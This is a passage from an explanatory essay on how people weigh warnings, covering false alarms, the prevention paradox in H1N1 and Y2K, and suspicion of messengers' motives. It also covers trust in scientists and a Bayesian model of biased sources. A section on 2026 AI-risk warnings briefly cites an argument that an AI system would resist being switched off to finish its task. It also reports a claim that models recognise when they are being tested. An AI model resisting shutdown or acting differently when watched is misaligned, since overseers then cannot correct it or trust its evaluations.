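If boarding up costs £100 and the storm would do £1,000 of damage, $C/L$ is 0.1, so the owner should act whenever the probability is above 10%. Suppose the owner receives 100 warnings, each with a 20% chance of a storm. Acting on them all costs £10,000, while ignoring them all costs about £20,000, because about 20 storms will strike. Heeding the warnings saves about half the money, even though about 80 are false alarms. If the probability were only just above 10%, nearly 90 of the 100 warnings would be false alarms, and heeding them all would still cost slightly less than ignoring them.

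A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents is worth taking even if up to 99% of the warnings are false alarms. A run of false alarms is also unsurprising. If ten independent warnings each have a 10% chance of being right, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will be false.

False alarms can also come from bad forecasting. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance when the true chance is 2% will have a high false alarm ratio, and people who act on those warnings will waste money. The calculation also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles, so someone who doubts that a precaution will work well may be right to ignore a warning that others should heed. And when the possible loss is enormous, the threshold can be so low that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to tell whether it exceeds the threshold,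 so the formula offers little help to either side.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but they will then miss more of the real dangers. American forecasters have done this with tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Their skill stayed the same, but because they raised their threshold for a warning, they issued fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

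If there is a cry wolf effect, each false alarm also weakens the response to the next warning. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* modelled trust in flood warnings and found that the best threshold for issuing them has to balance false alarms against missed floods. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice do about equal harm, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other. Stating the probability may work better than changing the threshold. People who hear that a storm has a 20% chance of striking have less reason to feel misled when it does not, and the experiment with seasonal forecasts found that people pay attention to such figures.

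### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Warnings about new dangers often lead to arguments over whether a false alarm was a mistake. One such argument followed the emergence of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, in April 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. By then the virus had infected nearly 30,000 people in 74 countries and killed 144 of them, according to Huang (2010).

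Health officials had spent years preparing for H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between humans. H1N1 spread to several countries within days, but the great majority of people who fell ill did not need hospital treatment.

In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (June 2010), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe stated that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the pandemic's seriousness. The Assembly condemned the waste of public money and the unjustified fears among Europeans, and raised the possibility that drug companies had influenced decisions. It also warned that a loss of confidence in health authorities could be disastrous if the next pandemic were more severe, which is essentially a fear of the cry wolf effect.

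Part of the dispute was about the word "pandemic". Critics believed that WHO had quietly dropped a requirement for severe illness so that it could declare one. An outside committee that WHO had convened to examine its response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, concluded in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) that the official definition had depended only on how far a disease had spread. But people suspected a secret change because one WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and because WHO altered some of its online documents without notice or explanation.

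WHO had also withheld the names of the experts who advised it on the declaration, to protect them from outside pressure. It published them only when it declared the pandemic over in August 2010, as Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010) reported. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but concluded that the secrecy had fed suspicion. It also criticised WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of the pandemic's severity.

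The committee defended the principle that, when the harm is uncertain but potentially serious, it is better "to err on the side of safety". The threshold calculation supports this, since nobody knew in June 2009 how dangerous the virus would become, and a mild outcome does not show that the precautions were unreasonable. But the Council of Europe also complained that WHO had been slow to revise its assessment as evidence of mildness accumulated. The threshold calculation does not justify such a delay, because the case for costly precautions weakens as $p$ falls.

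### When prevention works

The H1N1 virus turned out to be mild mostly because of the virus itself. In other cases a danger fails to appear because people heeded the warning. The prevention paradox is that a danger averted then looks like a danger that never existed. (Epidemiologists also use the term for a different idea, that most cases of a disease can occur among people at low risk.)

The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, the computer specialist Peter de Jager describes setting a personal computer's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switching the machine off and waiting. When it restarted, it showed the year as 1984. In 1993 he published a warning in *Computerworld*, which the magazine titled "Doomsday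 2000".

Organisations spent more than $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide, according to Scientific American. There were few serious failures when 2000 began. Some people concluded that the danger had been a fantasy, while officials replied that the repairs had averted it, and the small number of failures is consistent with both explanations.

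Countries that started their Y2K repairs late also had few failures, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But these countries are not a clean comparison group, because some of them had outside help. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* notes that multinational companies had helped some of the late starters. Motorola, for instance, used part of its $225 million budget to help Asian suppliers find possible faults.

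Later assessments of the Y2K bug disagree. In a lecture, the computer scientist Martyn Thomas (2017) argued that the problem was real and that the repair work had prevented much worse consequences. Specialists interviewed for CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* said that most software had needed no changes, and that many embedded chips could not have failed because they did not use calendar dates. Both could be right if a few dangerous faults were hidden among many harmless ones.

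The economist John Quiggin wrote 25 years after the millennium bug that almost nobody had changed their mind about it. In *Y2K*, he attributes this to the lack of serious research into either the danger or the value of the repairs. An American government report of only 30 pages called the repair programme a success, but concluded that small businesses would have done best to wait and fix whatever broke.

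The prevention paradox can also protect bad forecasters, because anyone whose prediction fails can say the warning prevented the disaster. De Jager's clock test was more convincing because other people could repeat it on their own computers, years before the date arrived and before anyone had spent money on repairs.

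## Suspecting the motives of those who warn

Programmers who warned about the Y2K bug could expect to earn money from fixing it, and the Council of Europe suspected that drug companies had influenced the response to H1N1. Neither interest shows that the warning was false. But people who cannot inspect the code or the virus themselves must decide whether to trust the person warning them, so they ask why that person is giving the warning, which psychologists call motive attribution.

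### How listeners infer motives

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described two principles people follow when they explain someone's actions. In discounting, they give one cause less weight because another could also explain the act. If a roofer says that your roof needs replacing, the roof may be in bad condition, but the roofer would also profit from saying so. In augmentation, they give a cause more weight because the person acted despite a reason not to. A roofer who says the roof will last another ten years has turned down a job, so the most likely explanation is that the roof is sound.

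In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the best-known experiment on how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion. Students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more or less power. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* gives the usual explanation, that people put more trust in a speaker who has nothing to gain.

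Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) pointed out that listeners can suspect a speaker of either a knowledge bias, which means honestly reporting a distorted view of the facts, or a reporting bias, which means knowing the facts but not reporting them truthfully. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict environmental measures. Before the speech, participants learned something that might explain the lawyer's position.

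| | Knowledge bias | Reporting bias |
|---|---|---|
| What participants learned | Whether the candidate had worked with environmental or industrial interests | Whether the audience was environmentalists and tourism businesses, or the company's workers |
| Their view of a candidate who said what they expected | Sincere, but with a biased view of the facts | Insincere |
| Effect on persuasion | Less persuasive than a candidate who surprised them | Less persuasive than a candidate who surprised them |

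A speaker can therefore convince everyone of their sincerity and still fail to persuade.

Wood lists nine earlier studies in which people generally found speakers more honest and more persuasive when they argued against expectation. In one exception, from 1968, speakers who said what people expected lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations. Wood also predicted that when a claim is very far from what listeners already think, they may not accept that the facts led the speaker to it, even if it runs against the speaker's interest. This may apply to warnings that a new technology could kill everyone, since that claim is very far from what most people already think.

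It makes sense to give less weight to a biased speaker. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) describes a completely biased source as one that says whatever suits its side, true or not, so its statements carry no information. When a partly biased source says something that hurts its own side, bias cannot explain the statement, so the claim is more likely to be true.

### What suspicion does to belief

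In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared how much an alleged motive and a flaw in the evidence affect people's attitudes to a claim. They gave 439 American students short scientific claims, for instance that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a damaging fact about the research or the researcher. Students rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale.

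| Damaging fact | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 |
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 |

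The four most damaging criticisms did not differ significantly from one another. A consulting fee did about as much damage as a missing control group, although a study without a control group shows almost nothing about cancer and a fee is only a reason to look more closely. The students could not do so, because the researchers had chosen claims that nobody would know anything about. It is odder that the students hardly cared about sloppiness, since a careless scientist can be just as wrong as a paid one.

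People can also distrust a speaker simply for wanting to be heeded. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012), in *Communicating climate science*, told some people that climate scientists aim to inform the public and others that they aim to persuade it to act. Those who expected persuasion trusted scientists less and were less willing to behave in environmentally friendly ways. In a follow-up, people who expected scientists to inform responded better to a text that listed facts about climate change, while those who expected persuasion responded better to one that contrasted each fact with a popular misconception. So open persuasion did not always backfire, and a mismatch between what people expected and what they read may have been more harmful. According to NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, the studies had only 57 and 114 participants, which is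 very few for such a complex pattern.

People suspect some groups more than others. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (de Gourville, Douglas and Sutton, 2025) surveyed 299 British students. It asked whether "climate scientists and their political allies" were deliberately misleading the public about global warming, and whether oil companies were. It also asked whether selfish interests were scheming to convince the public that warming is a major threat, or that it is not. On a seven-point scale, students agreed more with claims that the danger was being played down (4.01 on average) than with claims that it was being exaggerated (2.86). Those who doubted human-caused climate change were more inclined to suspect exaggeration and less inclined to suspect a cover-up.

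Among these students, those who suspected the scientists tended slightly to suspect the oil companies too (a correlation of 0.24), apparently because some people suspect plots in general. The two suspicions were unrelated in three American samples, where the questions about scientists and oil companies were not worded identically. Identical wording doesn't make the two charges equally reasonable, since people who suspect oil companies can point to documented financial ties between the industry and universities.

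Disbelieving a warning can lead people to suspect its source, as well as the other way round. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports an experiment in which people rated a source as less reliable after it made an unexpected claim and more reliable after an expected one. Young and de‐Wit cite similar findings that people more readily attribute bias to those whose claims seem implausible. Someone who says "I don't believe it, they're just selling something" may have disbelieved the warning first and looked for a motive afterwards. As with confirmation bias, this can be reasonable rather than defensive.

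### The nuclear winter dispute

In the 1980s, an accusation of political motive shaped the argument over nuclear winter. In December 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a calculation in *Science* that a nuclear war could freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sagan had already announced the result that October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, three weeks before *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, aired on television. He also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the result called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

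Critics replied that the science served the campaign for disarmament. Kelley's discounting principle explains why this accusation worked, since Sagan's politics would account for the warning whether or not the calculation was right. The publicity before publication made the accusation easier to believe. Young and de-Wit mention a similar, more recent case in which Republicans came to see the journal *Nature* as more biased after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden for president.

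Nobody could have predicted from Sagan's views on disarmament how cold a nuclear winter would be, or how estimates of the cooling would change as models improved. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the moderating effect of the oceans. *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), by the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, reported that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter, though still enough to seriously harm agriculture. This seemed to vindicate critics who had suspected exaggeration, but in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a full-scale war would cause severe cooling for years.

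### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post on X. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the post, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

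Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon complained that the companies' safety work cannot keep up with the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not call the safety work fake. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but expected racing to force it to cut corners.

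Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, then backed him publicly. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on track to find one.

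Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people read Hubinger's reply as either a public relations blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing. Similar estimates were already public. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the year before that there was a 25% chance things would go very badly.

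### The case for suspicion

Sellers normally play down the dangers of their products, so a company that warns about its own technology seems to be arguing against its interest, like a criminal who argues for stronger courts. People who call the warnings marketing think they serve the company's interest, because saying that AI could end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors want to hear.

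The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, meaning criticism or alarm that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics outside the industry who believed companies' boasts about their technology but predicted terrible results instead of wonderful ones. For example, a critic who says that social media companies can control people's minds is repeating a flattering version of what those companies tell advertisers. Such a critic is credulous rather than greedy, so criti-hype in Vinsel's sense is closer to a knowledge bias. Anthropic, by contrast, is accused of profiting from the alarm, which would be a reporting bias.

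Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that even a sincere warning about AI can work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". Companies that need enormous investment have to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying that AI could wipe out humanity makes it sound that powerful. In Serazio's account, the warning also implies that AI can handle everyday tasks such as work emails.

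This is plausible for investors, but Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't address customers this way. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, and fear of extinction seems unlikely to make it more popular. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, and a ban would badly hurt the companies' share prices. Neither side has produced figures showing whether the warnings earn the companies more than they cost them.

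The industry's record gives better grounds for suspicion. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points to a public call for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems, which Elon Musk and others signed in March 2023. None of the executives who signed it stopped work, and Musk was setting up a new AI company that month.

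The companies' failure to stop is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. An executive who wanted everyone to pause, but expected rivals to carry on, might also have kept going. Stanciuc describes the companies as trapped in this way, each believing that if it stopped alone, it would hand the lead to whoever worries least. An insincere executive would also find this belief very convenient, so carrying on does little to show whether an executive is sincere.

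Kayser-Bril mainly argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Tobacco companies responded to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, in his account, draw attention to future dangers so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He notes that in September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's language about extinction, praised its voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI law. This order of events is consistent with his theory, but also with von der Leyen taking the danger seriously and then changing course under ordinary economic pressure.

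Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but did not make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators could still be distracted, because even if they worry about both kinds of harm, they have limited time and votes to address them.

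Many people who suspect that the warnings are marketing do not think AI is harmless. At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility in the warnings. The computer scientist Senén Barro said there was no basis for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, but that AI had become capable enough to cause clear concern about cybersecurity. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, regards the companies as the greater threat, mainly because they harm the environment. Sceptics' motives can be suspected too. Barro complained that governments had neglected to fund academic AI research, and a hostile listener could discount his scepticism for that reason.

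### The case for sincerity

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than today's AI companies, so nobody can have invented it to sell chatbots. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, and said it would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to stay under control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. But a company can still use an old idea to make money, so this history is better evidence about Turing's motives than about the motives of people who give the warning in 2026.

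Some of the people who warn about AI today do not work for AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, is a university professor. Academics can gain attention and research money by raising alarm, but a share listing by Anthropic would not explain their warnings.

Others had a financial stake and were willing to lose it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, or become his own. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Mills adds that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his wealth.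 OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if fear made AI companies in general look more valuable. But his post accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to raise its share price. He also gained a very large audience, which some people would value highly.

Hubinger's position is different because he stayed at Anthropic. His statement that AI could kill everyone might serve as an advertisement, but it is harder to see his statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling such a system as one. Most companies would keep quiet about that before selling shares. A sceptic could answer that candour is part of Anthropic's image as a more cautious company than its rivals. But if boasts and admissions both count as marketing, no statement from Anthropic could count as sincere, and nothing its employees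 say could be evidence for or against the theory.

Evidence of sincerity also addresses only half of the suspicion that Eagly and colleagues described. People who give up money probably mean what they say, but they may still have a knowledge bias. Companies known for worrying about AI presumably attract people who already worry about it, and these people then spend their working days together. Sincere people can be wrong, as when some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings in 2011 announcing that the world would end on 21 May.

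### Is the training delay a costly signal?

A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Suppose that looking cautious is worth $G$ to a company, through better publicity or friendlier regulators, and that a cautious act costs it $C$. A company that only wants to look cautious will perform the act if $C$ is less than $G$. A company that cares about safety also places some value $V$ on the safety itself, so it will accept a higher cost. The act separates the two only when

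$$G < C < G + V$$

If the cost is below $G$, both kinds of company will pay it, and onlookers learn nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

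Within days, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate doesn't measure how much Anthropic loses, since a company could in principle lose a great deal by waiting while its competitors carried on, even if the world gained almost nothing. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of its progress probably does too, and it can use the time to prepare a better training run.

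Outsiders therefore have little reason to think that the cost exceeded $G$. They cannot confirm when the training would otherwise have started, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could probably accept a six-week delay. The pause on releases seems more expensive, because customers who want the newest model may go elsewhere, but a company afraid of lawsuits might pause releases too. The delay is a weak signal because it is only slightly more probable if Anthropic is sincere than if it is not. A longer pause that outside inspectors could verify would be a stronger signal, as would one that allowed a competitor to overtake Anthropic.

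The delay may still be a good idea. But when a sensible precaution requires little sacrifice, taking it doesn't prove anything about motives.

### When a motive is evidence

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is testimony, offered as a personal view and based on years of experience that nobody else can examine. Listeners have little to judge it by except his competence and his reasons for speaking, so it is fair to ask about his shares. The same applies to Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe.

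Motive matters much less when listeners can check the claim. Peter de Jager may have hoped to profit from Y2K, but anyone could repeat his clock test. Thompson and Schneider could build a better model without knowing Sagan's politics. Listeners can check arguments too. If a company's employee argues that an AI system would resist being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its task, the reasoning is as good or as bad as it would be from someone with no financial stake.

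Outsiders can check most evidence about AI only in part. Coxon told Mills that models now know when people are testing them and think about it. Outside researchers can look for this in released models, but they have to take a company's word about unreleased ones. Even when others can reproduce the data a company publishes, the company has chosen which experiments to publish. Its interest in seeming powerful or safe is therefore a reason to ask what it left out, but not to doubt that the published result occurred.

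Checking a warning takes effort as well as access, and people make that effort when they think the matter affects them. Chaiken (1980) found that readers who cared about the outcome responded to the number of arguments in a message, while those who did not care responded to how likeable the communicator was. People may use both likeability and motive as substitutes for reading the arguments, though the two are different.

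People who cannot check a warning themselves can compare what people with different interests say, and look for statements that go against the speaker's own interests. Barro thinks the talk of extinction is baseless, so his concern about cybersecurity is hard to explain as part of the same campaign. Hubinger works for Anthropic, so his admission that the company has no plan deserves more weight than his praise for its efforts.

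## Trust in the messenger, and how much distrust should lower belief

People who suspect that a speaker has a motive to exaggerate are right to ignore the warning entirely only if the speaker would have given it whatever the facts were. Otherwise the warning carries some information, and how much depends on how capable and honest the speaker is.

### What trust rests on

Researchers have proposed more than a dozen qualities that make people trust a source of information about risk. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report that most of these qualities fall under competence, honesty and goodwill towards the people at risk. Politicians and industry score especially badly on the last two. People also say they trust friends and family highly, even on subjects where they think their friends know less than they do. Eiser and White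 suspect that these people are answering the easier question of whether they trust their friends in general.

The psychologists Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle distinguish between confidence, which comes from a source's track record, and social trust, which comes from a sense that the source shares one's values. A farmer may be confident that a chemical company can measure how toxic its pesticide is, but still not trust the company to decide how much toxicity is acceptable.

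Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this account on 152 students, who estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as canoeing and taking heroin. For each activity, they saw one figure from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One source's figures were typically off by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. The students saw the correct answers for the first 16 activities but not the last 16, so they could learn early on which source was more accurate.

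In those last rounds, the students' estimates were closer to the more accurate adviser's figures. The students also gave more weight to an adviser who shared their opinions on matters such as the importance of money, and to one of their own sex and age group. Accuracy and shared values had separate effects, as Siegrist and Earle's model predicts.

An adviser's opinion of money has no bearing on how many canoeists drown, so the students had little reason to let it influence them. Outside the laboratory, shared values can be more relevant. Anyone who issues warnings has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad they think a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. Listeners who weigh those two mistakes as the source does can expect it to warn them when they would want a warning.

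Trust does not always matter much or make people more careful. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2022) notes that it plays only a minor part when people believe they know enough to judge a danger themselves. The paper also cites a review of research on natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, in which people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take precautions, apparently because they expected the authorities to protect them. Most of this research consists of surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect, as *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) points out.

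### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust takes a long time to build and that a single mistake can destroy it. He and his colleagues had asked people how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07.

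People may have reacted more strongly to the bad news because many of them already disliked nuclear power. Eiser and White tested this by describing similar events in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for nuclear power, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that those with clear opinions interpreted news in line with those opinions. Bad news still had more effect than good news on undecided people. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did, whether the news was good or bad. Slovic's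 asymmetry seems to hold for undecided people, but prior attitudes account for much of what he found.

Losing trust quickly can also be sensible. Suppose a carelessly run plant has an accident on one day in 1,000, and a well-run plant on one day in 100,000. An accident then multiplies the odds that a plant is carelessly run by 100. A day without an accident lowers those odds by only about 0.1%, because careless plants also get through most days safely. Cancelling out one accident would take nearly 13 years without another. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers a similar explanation for why people lose trust in automated advice so quickly. People who expect accurate advice learn a lot from one bad error, but people who expect erratic advice learn little from one good answer, because erratic advisers are sometimes right.

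By the same reasoning, good news should count for more when it covers many days. Eiser and White found that a good policy at a nuclear plant raised trust about twice as much as a single good event did, and about as much as a bad policy lowered it.

Eiser and White also compared kinds of mistakes. In one scenario, managers shut down a nuclear plant and warned local residents, but a faulty warning system turned out to be the cause. People said this would increase their trust, and by more than if the managers had openly reported a real danger. A false alarm that managers kept from residents did not lower trust. Trust fell most when managers missed a real danger and were not open about it, and much less when they admitted missing it. Eiser and White called these results preliminary. They tested only single false alarms, so their findings are compatible with a small cry wolf effect after many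 false alarms. The scenarios also involved a danger that people already feared and a shutdown that required no sacrifice from them.

### Carbon footprints and political posts

People also judge scientists by how they live. *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, reports two surveys in which Americans read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy. About 3,000 people took part, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants found researchers with a large carbon footprint much less credible than those with a small one, and were less inclined to save energy themselves after reading about them. The effects were large whether or not people considered climate change important.

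The same team repeated the test with 3,646 people in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019). Participants imagined a talk by a leading climate scientist, after which someone in the audience asked how much energy he used at home. In one version he replied that he had a modest home with a low energy bill, and in the other a large home with a high one. His credibility, on a scale from −1 to +1, was 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second. People were also more likely to support the policy he recommended if his footprint was small. In a further study, a scientist who had reduced a large footprint regained much of the lost credibility.

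The credibility scale exaggerates how much people doubted what the scientist said. Two of its six items asked whether his behaviour was consistent with his advice and whether he had good reasons for his behaviour. Someone who trusted his science completely could still have rated him lower on both. Each item can change the score by up to 0.33, so together they could explain the whole gap of 0.44, but they cannot explain the drop in support for his policies.

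A climate scientist's high energy bill is weak evidence that he doesn't take his own warning seriously, and it doesn't show that the science is wrong. The evidence is weak because one household makes almost no difference to the climate, so someone convinced of the danger might still keep a large house. The bill is more relevant to his advice, since people may reasonably wonder why they should make a sacrifice he has avoided.

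Scientists who recommend policies seem to lose less credibility than many of them fear. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. His credibility did not fall when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but it did when he called for more nuclear power plants. Since both are policy recommendations, people seem to have objected to the nuclear proposal rather than to advocacy itself. None of the statements changed how much people trusted climate scientists in general.

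Party politics damages a messenger's credibility more. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts modelled on real tweets. The table shows how much less credible respondents found these academics than politically neutral ones.

| Political leaning of the academic's posts | Loss of credibility |
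|---|---|
| Moderately Democratic | 7% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% |
| Strongly Republican | 39% |

These averages combine Democrats and Republicans, who responded differently. Democrats rated Democratic academics about as highly as neutral ones but rated Republican academics lower, while Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican academics. This looks like what Siegrist and Earle call social trust, in which people give more credit to those who share their values.

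The result from Alabrese and colleagues is compatible with that of Kotcher and colleagues, although Alabrese and colleagues contrast the two. A climate scientist who recommends limits on emissions is talking about their own subject, while one who posts about abortion is mostly revealing their political side. However, in a further experiment with profiles of economists, just sharing politically charged research lowered the economists' credibility with readers on the other side. The team also asked 128 scientists to predict how much political posts reduce a scientist's credibility, and they overestimated the effect.

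### How much people trust scientists

Most people trust scientists. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) and found an average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest, 56% thought they cared about people's wellbeing, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Scientists who want more trust therefore have more to gain from showing that they are honest and willing to listen than from showing that they are qualified.

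Bearth and Siegrist find little evidence of a general collapse of trust in science. The United States is a partial exception. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 76% of Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down 11 points since the start of the pandemic. The share is 22 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. But Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did until about the turn of the century, so low trust is not a permanent feature of conservative politics.

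### A model of a biased source

These studies describe how much people trust a source, but not how much they should believe it. A simple model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. It describes a source by two numbers. Skill, $a$, is the probability that the source reports correctly when it goes by the evidence. Bias, $b$, is the probability that it gives a warning regardless of the evidence. Competence corresponds roughly to $a$, while doubts about honesty or goodwill raise $b$.

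A source can give a warning because it is biased or because it went by the evidence and concluded that there is a danger. If the danger is real, the probability of a warning is $b + (1-b)a$. If the danger is not real, an unbiased source gives a warning only by mistake, so the probability is $b + (1-b)(1-a)$. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

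$$LR = \frac{b + (1-b)a}{b + (1-b)(1-a)}$$

The listener updates their belief by multiplying the odds they gave the danger beforehand by this ratio. Suppose they thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the source has a skill of 0.9. With no bias, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds become 9 to 9, so belief rises to 50%. The table shows how bias reduces this effect.

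| Bias ($b$) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 24% |
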